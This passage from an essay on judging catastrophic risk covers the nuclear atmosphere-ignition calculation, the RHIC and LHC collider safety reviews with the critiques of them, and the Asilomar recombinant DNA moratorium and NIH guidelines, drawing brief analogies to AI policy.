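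The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked into the figure while studying the safety of particle colliders. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no result from which to derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary. Bethe thought it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton never corrected Buck's article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, and did regard three in a million as roughly the limit of acceptable risk.

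If so, this is a rare case of somebody stating the number that a bounded-risk standard requires. The number was not especially cautious, since a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average. Bethe was making a different kind of claim, that well-tested physics rules out ignition. Someone who had not checked the argument, as Compton apparently had not, could reasonably put a small probability on a mistake in it.

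### Who made the decision

Compton and Oppenheimer decided by the lake in Michigan to continue with the bomb while others worked out the risk, because they feared that German scientists would build one first. The pressure increased after that. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a project that employed a thousandth of the American population at its peak and kept to a strict timetable, since the bombs had to be ready before the war ended. Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test, so the original reason for the hurry no longer applied.

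German leaders discussed a related danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might never stop, and got no definite answer. Speer wrote later that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. But according to Nautilus, the German programme stayed small because its scientists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, not because of this danger.

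The people building the American bomb were also the ones who judged it safe. No known record shows that they raised the question of ignition with the country's civilian leaders, and secrecy kept it from the public and from physicists outside the project. In March 1946, before the next tests, Percy Bridgman, an eminent outside expert on high pressures, warned Bethe that an underwater explosion might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a huge disaster looked "exceedingly weak". He also worried that the public would turn against science if people later found out that the evidence had been flimsy.

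The insiders were right about ignition, and an outside review would probably have agreed. Their judgement deserves less trust on dangers that fell on other people. The decision to test also exposed those people to risk without their consent.

### Dangers that the physicists missed or left aside

The Trinity explosion scattered radioactive fallout over ranches and small towns in New Mexico. Physicists at Los Alamos had warned of this danger before the test, and the army had soldiers ready to evacuate people. But nobody warned the residents, and the army didn't move them out even when the fallout arrived. They learned what the explosion had been only after the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. The number who became ill as a result is still disputed, partly because nobody tracked their health at the time. Better physics would not have protected the residents, because the project put secrecy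 and its timetable ahead of choosing a more remote site or telling people to leave.

In the Castle Bravo test, by contrast, the designers got the physics wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the designers believed that only the lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and supplied most of the extra energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. According to Nielsen, more than a thousand people had serious radiation exposure.

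Nielsen compares Castle Bravo with the earlier calculation and is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. This wasn't merely luck, because the two sets of calculations were of different kinds, even though the same laboratory did both with similar physics. In LA-602, the physicists didn't know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the highest rate that the size of a nucleus seemed to allow. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the actual yield, and they left out the contribution of a reaction they knew too little about. If they had assumed that lithium-7 reacted as strongly as it possibly could, they would have had a much higher upper limit on the yield and a reason to clear a larger area. Castle Bravo is therefore better evidence against trusting a best estimate than against trusting a deliberately pessimistic one. But it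 also shows that leading physicists can overlook an important reaction even when they know the stakes are high.

LA-602 also left out the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Wiescher and Langanke note that the nuclear tests of the 1950s and 1960s roughly doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction can't sustain itself, so it didn't affect whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which was the question Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to answer.

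Nuclear winter went unnoticed for much longer. In the early 1980s, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and others argued that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool the whole planet. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had built tens of thousands of warheads, and governments had been planning for nuclear war for over thirty years without considering the effect. Neither a better nitrogen calculation nor a weapons test could have revealed it, because it depends on how cities burn and how soot moves through the upper atmosphere, and a single explosion in a desert or over an atoll sets fire to very little. Researchers still disagree about how severe the cooling would be.

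### Colliders and the argument from cosmic rays

The public learned of the fears about particle colliders before the machines were running, and demanded an answer. A collider accelerates particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. That July, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a different possibility, a "strangelet", and called a disaster from one "not plausible". Newspapers took up the story. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report before the end of the month.

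Jaffe, Busza and colleagues answered three months later, and the collider started the following year. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered three ways in which the machine might destroy the Earth or more of the universe. They dismissed black holes because gravity in the collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak to create them. Another fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, in which case a violent enough collision could start a change that would spread through the universe at the speed of light.

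The reviewers gave most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks along with the usual kinds. A strangelet could be dangerous only if such matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, heavy-ion collisions can make them, and they have negative charge. A positive lump would repel ordinary nuclei, but a negative one would attract them and might convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the planet. The reviewers found each condition unlikely and saw "no reason to delay" the collider.

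The reviewers also relied on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years. They estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the surface of the Moon at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying it. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The comparison with cosmic rays is stronger for the collapse of empty space, because any such event in our part of the universe would already have reached us. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place without causing one, which limits the chance of RHIC doing so to at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

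Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect comparison for a collider. Whatever a cosmic ray creates there keeps moving fast and might break up before it can do harm, whereas two beams meeting head-on can leave something almost at rest. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to avoid this problem by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced slow, dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would eventually end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see the explosions. But this reasoning fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged these gaps, and replied that no limit on the risk is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics in pursuit of a worst case. They rested their conclusion mainly on theory.

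*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, which had a rival programme. CERN's physicists nevertheless found RHIC safe, but they had an interest in that conclusion too, because they were planning heavy-ion collisions of their own.

Those collisions would take place in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva. CERN's managers commissioned a safety report, published in 2003, and then an update. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), compares the machine with cosmic rays in more detail. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000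 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

The reviewers also dealt with the difference in speed. Some speculative theories allow the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed that radiation directly, so the reviewers considered what would happen if the black holes were stable. If they carry electric charge, those made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. If they are neutral, they might pass straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and those stars have survived too. In theories where the black holes would grow too slowly to affect such stars, they would also take billions of years to harm the Earth.

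Opponents also sued to stop the LHC but failed, and CERN started it in September 2008. Of the cases in this history, the colliders come closest to a demand for confidence in safety before operation that worked in practice. Critics asked for that assurance and got it, but they did not get an independent judgement of how much risk was acceptable. The review at RHIC took four physicists about three months.

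### Kent's criticism

Kent thought the reviewers had misjudged the significance of their own risk estimates. The CERN physicists had used cosmic rays to put the chance of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, and regarded this limit as reassuring on its own. Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and found that it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. The most pessimistic limit in the revised Brookhaven report, one in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

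The first version of the Brookhaven report said that limits on the risk as high as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the physicists who wrote it removed the phrase and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version. He found that Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

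For comparison, Kent looked at British rules for radioactive waste, which require natural events that might seriously harm a few people near a disposal site to have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year. Applying the same standard to all of humanity gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, roughly two million times stricter than the CERN physicists' figure. Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter.

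The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. This is a weak reply, since risk analysts do it routinely. A better one is that the collider had benefits. Others proposed accepting any artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not usually justify adding an avoidable one.

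The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper limit on the risk, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. Kent also described the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets as generally convincing. The criticism shows that the cosmic-ray limits for strangelets were not enough by themselves, and that the reviewers had no agreed standard to compare them with. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before any experiment, and to involve experts who had nothing to gain from it.

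### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The collider reviews produced some extremely small numbers. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of anything, because the reasoning behind the number might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

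P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Here P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Of these quantities, a safety report usually gives only this one. The second term is the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case.

Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The true risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

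| Safety case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One argument with a far smaller calculated risk | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two independent arguments | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Cutting the calculated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰ barely changes the overall risk, because almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Adding a second argument helps much more, even one with a 1% chance of being flawed. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is one in 100,000, and the overall risk falls about ninetyfold. This is why Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole analysis for the LHC, in which each argument still applies if the previous one fails. The same reasoning favours LA-602, because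 the low temperature of the explosion, the small volume of heated air and the loss of energy to radiation would each hinder a fire.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 study of biomedical journals by Cokol, Iossifov and others, whose statistical model suggested that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be withdrawn if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. The CERN physicists' strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the calculation would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk it was meant to estimate. The cosmic-ray argument did have a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety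 than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than 10⁻¹² per year.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent writes that physicists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, and rarely think about a scenario that requires two or three such hypotheses to be true. But when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible". Kent wanted a second team assigned to look for flaws in the case for safety.

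Ord and colleagues also argued that the LHC's safety report should not settle the question. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the report had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe if the report was flawed would then have to be below about 0.15%, and they thought it overconfident to assume this without a substantive argument.

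The formula alone does not settle that question, because a flaw in a safety argument does not make a speculative danger real. Jaffe and colleagues argue that the assumptions that would invalidate the cosmic-ray limits do not make dangerous strangelets more likely. If the safety argument fails, but each of the four conditions for a disaster has only a 1% chance of being true and the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸, far below 0.15%. The conditions may not be independent, since one deep mistake about how quarks behave could make several of them more likely at once. Still, this is the kind of substantive argument that Ord and colleagues asked for, and it makes the LHC look considerably safer than their illustration does.

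The formula calls for extra caution only where somebody has described a way the disaster could happen. A common objection is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links the pencil to a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out.

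### When calculation is enough

Calculation can therefore give confidence in advance only about a hazard that someone has identified. Teller's question about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was precise enough for others to answer, because they knew which nuclei might react, what would heat them and how the energy would escape. Nobody asked an equally precise question about the climate effects of smoke from burning cities until the 1980s.

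The physicists also need a theory they can trust in the conditions of the test. By 1945 they understood the repulsion between nuclei and the radiation from fast electrons well, and where they lacked data they could assume a pessimistic upper limit. In 1954 they didn't know enough about lithium-7 and didn't assume such a limit.

Evidence from cosmic rays partly relaxes both requirements. If nature has already produced the same collisions many times, the survival of planets and stars is evidence against both the dangers in the reports and those nobody has thought of. But this works only where the natural version closely resembles the artificial one, and few technologies have a natural version. The harms of most technologies also depend on what people do with them, which no theory predicts nearly as accurately as nuclear physics predicts collisions. These problems make it hard to do similar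 calculations for AI, as some people have called for.

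## Judging danger by contained experiment in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists had no theory that could predict whether a new kind of bacterium would make people ill. The direct way to find out was to make the bacterium and test it, but they worried that doing so was dangerous. They put off some of this work for seven months, resumed most of it behind barriers, and lowered the barriers as they learned more. The Future of Life Institute cited this pause as a precedent for AI.

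### Paul Berg's abandoned experiment

Bacteria carry most of their genes on a chromosome, but many also have small loops of DNA called plasmids. Biologists can use an enzyme to cut plasmids and DNA from another organism, then mix the two. Some of the loops close again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. When such a loop is put back into a bacterium, the cell copies the loop each time it divides. Biologists can then grow large amounts of a single gene to study, and sometimes get the bacteria to make the protein it codes for, such as insulin. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own.

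Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to copy the virus's DNA inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971, she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that if the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population.

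Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg saw no real danger at first, but consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment that autumn. Berg's group then joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube but never put the product into living cells. Mertz later found a much easier way to make such hybrids, and destroyed the ones she made.

Biologists already had some evidence about SV40 itself, because some batches of early polio vaccine, grown in monkey kidney cells, had contained the virus. At a meeting in January 1973, specialists reviewed what they knew about the several million people who had received it and found no sign of extra cancer. This was reassuring about the virus, but nobody had ever been exposed to a gut bacterium carrying its genes. Around the same time, Berg had the laboratory's staff tested for antibodies to SV40. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar,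 Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, all of them had been exposed, though none was ill. Ordinary laboratory practice was therefore clearly not going to contain the new hybrids, whether or not they were dangerous.

Berg's original method was laborious, so few people could have repeated it. That changed in 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford combined genes from different plasmids with a single enzyme and grew the result in bacteria. A few months later, they did the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow from Berg's laboratory. Other scientists began asking for the plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

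### The July 1974 letter

Biologists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Its eleven members published their recommendations in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

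- Building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combinations already existed in nature.
- Linking DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself inside cells.

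The committee was more lenient about a third kind of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria. Animal cells often contain DNA sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so the committee wanted biologists to weigh any such plan carefully, but did not ask them to stop. All other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any experiments had tested the hazards. It also accepted that the deferral would postpone some worthwhile research and might end some of it for good.

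The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Biologists could therefore resume work on a hybrid without knowing how dangerous it was, once they had an adequate way to contain it.

Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere observed it, although many doubted the concerns or disliked how the committee had announced them. It probably helped that the committee had kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that colleagues would accept it.

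### How Asilomar ended the pause

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. On the second day, James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for the pause to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped to start.

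Biologists knew little more about the hazards than they had in July. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, did present experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for the participants to digest this kind of evidence.

The participants made more progress on barriers. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, which means working with bacteria, plasmids and viruses that are too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer virus on paper.

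On the last day, the participants voted overwhelmingly to let work go ahead with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson, who wanted fewer restrictions, and Cohen, who objected to approving a text without seeing the wording.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June, said that few if any participants believed the research to be free of risk. Little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. The organisers justified going ahead with a rule that the effectiveness of the containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated ...". They expected the first estimates to be intuitive, so they started with strict standards and planned to revise them.

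| Level of risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from frogs, flies and other cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
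| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses, mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

The ranking rested on plausible guesses. For example, it ranked experiments with mammalian DNA as more dangerous than those with frog DNA because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Like the standard in the AI letter, the rule called for bounded risk without stating how much risk was acceptable in any experiment, but it was far more specific about what to do.

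Some experiments stayed off limits because no existing laboratory or bacterium could contain them well enough. Biologists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copy toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. But they could now do most of the animal-virus experiments that the letter had put on hold, usually with weakened bacteria in a moderate-risk laboratory.

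Most of those weakened bacteria did not exist yet, but the organisers expected them soon and thought they would make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". The conference had therefore met the second half of the letter's condition rather than the first, partly by relying on bacteria that had yet to be developed.

### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar statement into rules. Its new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as a stopgap. The NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976.

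The NIH set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves attached to airtight cabinets. It added three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, meant using K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, biologists had to weaken K-12 further, for instance by making it die in sunlight or bile and depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to send the committee data on how well it survived. The guidelines required a particular combination of physical and biological containment for each permitted type of experiment, and prohibited a few types altogether.

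Scientists who took NIH money had to follow the rules, and other federal agencies adopted them too, but private companies did not have to follow them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, many of them meant to close this gap, but Talbot reports that none reached the floor of either house.

The first big change in the scientific assessment came in June 1977, when experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the E. coli strain K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. Recombinant DNA research itself provided further reassurance by showing that animal genes contain stretches that the cell must cut out before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so an animal gene copied whole into a bacterium would usually do nothing.

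The NIH took a year and a half to act on the Falmouth consensus. It published drafts, held hearings and wrote to more than 2,500 people. In December 1978, it lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also created a procedure for further changes, and then revised the guidelines about every three months. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools.

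### Testing the fear on mice

The Falmouth experts relied on general knowledge of K-12. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH tested a risk closer to the one Pollack originally feared. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours. They copied its DNA in bacteria, gave mice various preparations of the bacteria and the recombinant DNA, and checked whether the animals became infected.

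The team worked under high containment at Fort Detrick in Maryland, once a centre of germ-warfare research. A plaintiff sued to stop the experiment. In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), Judge John Lewis Smith found that the NIH had taken the "hard look" at the risks that the law required, and the experiment went ahead.

Martin and Rowe's group published the results in 1979. Most of the preparations did not infect the mice, and the others were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself.

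Critics disputed *Time*'s description of tests of this kind as "worst case" experiments. A column on *Grist* argues that a real worst-case test would have used bacteria likely to thrive in the animals, and that the committee planning the experiment avoided them partly for political reasons. Others found the results themselves alarming. An opponent of further relaxation cited a December 1979 *Nature* article by Rosenberg and Simon as evidence of danger. Some of the preparations had infected mice, so viral DNA copied in bacteria could still become active in an animal. The same opponent pointed to Stuart Levy's research on how well supposedly disabled strains survived, and complained that many of the questions from Falmouth were still open.

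These objections limit what the experiment can prove, but they do not invalidate it, because the preparations were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus. If hardier bacteria had delivered the DNA a thousand times more effectively, the preparations would still have been at least ten thousand times less infectious. The margin would be less reassuring for a bacterium that settled in the gut and kept multiplying there, so the case for safety also needed the separate evidence that K-12 does not do this. The polyoma work also addressed only one of the letter's two types of experiment, and gave no evidence on whether it was wise to give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

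The NIH relaxed its rules a few months before the results appeared, so the best-known direct test of the danger mostly confirmed a decision that officials had already made on other grounds.

### The scientists change their minds

By then, several of the people who had raised the alarm had withdrawn it. In about 1978, while Congress was still considering a law, someone drafted a statement in the name of signatories of the 1974 letter. It called their earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted" and gave four main pieces of evidence. More than 250 studies using recombinant DNA had caused no apparent harm. Where biologists had checked, modified organisms did not compete successfully with their unmodified relatives. There were growing signs that similar combinations of DNA arise in nature. And experts on infectious disease almost all agreed that K-12 could not colonise a normal gut or become a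 pathogen by acquiring a bit of foreign DNA.

The number of studies is the weakest evidence here. If every study had carried a 1% chance of causing noticeable harm, there would still have been about an 8% chance of seeing none in 250. Most of the studies also took place behind barriers, so a clean record could reflect good containment as easily as harmless organisms. The findings about K-12 and about competition are better evidence, because they give a reason why an escape would be harmless. The point about nature is similar to the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders. If bacteria have long been picking up foreign DNA, laboratories that insert it are doing little that is new.

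The signatories also used the statement to lobby Congress not to regulate their own field, warning of a costly bureaucracy that would hold back research. That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and there is plenty. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, a 1981 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes largely ill-founded, though it did not call the techniques free of risk. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that millions of experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public health, and that the people who had seen no risk at all in 1975 had been right.

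### Was the pause a mistake?

Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Watson as later calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" of which scientists should be ashamed. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he had any regrets, he said it had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again.

The pause was a false alarm in the sense that the hazard turned out to be absent or negligible. Whether it was a bad decision depends on what people could have known in 1974. Grace (2015) examined this question in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Grace found no strong evidence that biologists had come close to a disaster, and no strong argument for safety that they clearly should have noticed. Scientists still disagree about this. Grace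 also points out that people could urge caution without believing that harm was likely, because a small chance of a cancer epidemic would have been reason enough.

Watson's side has a better argument about the years after the pause. Much of the knowledge that eventually settled the matter came from people who study gut infections, few of whom were involved at the start. At Asilomar, Anderson asked the members of one panel which of them had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Some of the reasoning behind the Falmouth workshop's verdict two years later was already available in 1975. If the organisers had brought in more of the right specialists earlier, the strict rules might not have lasted so long.

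Those rules probably hindered research more than the pause itself, which lasted seven months and covered only two types of experiment. Insulin is the clearest case. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. Boyer, who had just co-founded Genentech, had chemists build an artificial gene instead, which was exempt from this restriction. Genentech's scientists and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin in September 1978, three months before the NIH relaxed its rules.

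The rules therefore changed how researchers came to produce insulin, and perhaps who did it first, but it is hard to show that they delayed it much. Berg and Singer say that medical products took longer than predicted because the experiments were harder than expected. There were smaller losses for individual scientists. David Baltimore, who also signed the letter, set aside some of his polio research, and Mertz gave up the chance to be the first person to clone a gene.

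In return, biologists got safer laboratories. Many had come from other fields and had never learned to handle microbes, and Grace reports that their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Better training and equipment would have been worth having even without recombinant DNA.

The precautions might not have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. In early 1977, a UCSF researcher racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and the team carried on for several weeks after discovering the breach before destroying the clones. Grace illustrates the effect of imperfect barriers with organisms that escape about once a month and better procedures that halve the chance of escape. If each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy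 civilisation, they delay its destruction by about a month.

Asilomar was a sensible way to deal with a hazard that might have caused outbreaks, though it would have been a poor response to one that might have killed everyone. Given what people knew in 1974, a short, narrow pause seems a reasonable sacrifice for protection against outbreaks.

Biologists learned little about the hazard during the pause itself, though. Berg and Singer admit that the conference still had few data on which to base a scientific judgement. The seven months produced a plan for containment, and biologists then learned most of what they needed by working behind the barriers. As in the worked example above, they used the wait to prepare a contained trial. Berg and Singer conclude that guidelines that change promptly with the evidence would help governments avoid two common mistakes: acting only after something has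 done visible harm, and keeping strict rules long after they know the risk is small.

### Who got to decide

Even if every safety judgement at Asilomar had been perfect, the process could still be criticised because the people who set the rules were mostly the people who wanted to do the experiments. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not invite him.

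The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The group argued in *Dealing With Experts* that scientists' careers often depend on exploiting a discovery quickly, so they do not face the same balance of benefits and risks as most working people.

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, although both men had signed the letter. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most of the participants at Asilomar did not know about it. When one of Cohen's co-authors asked him about the application there, Cohen refused to discuss it.

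Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, whose concerns had started the debate, told an interviewer that he would probably have explained them away if his own research had been at stake. Scientists also wanted to write their own rules to keep politicians out. On the third evening of the Asilomar conference, a group of lawyers described what might happen to scientists if somebody fell ill, and the participants became much keener to agree on rules.

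Berg and Singer reply that the conference left out the ethical questions deliberately, because it was short, the applications were still speculative, and the possible danger to public health was more urgent. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but it does less to explain why biologists should decide how much danger the public ought to accept. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told the participants that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio" and that this was a decision for society. An exchange at the January 1973 meeting shows what he meant, because more biology could not have settled it. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for progress against cancer, and Watson answered that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the research.

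The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. Campos's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a crowded hearing in the summer of 1976 where a protester held up a sign that read "No recombination without representation!" The city council halted the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a review board of residents. They included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. The NIH opened up its own process in 1978 by adding seats on its advisory committee for people with expertise in law, ethics and public health and requiring every local safety committee to include two outsiders.

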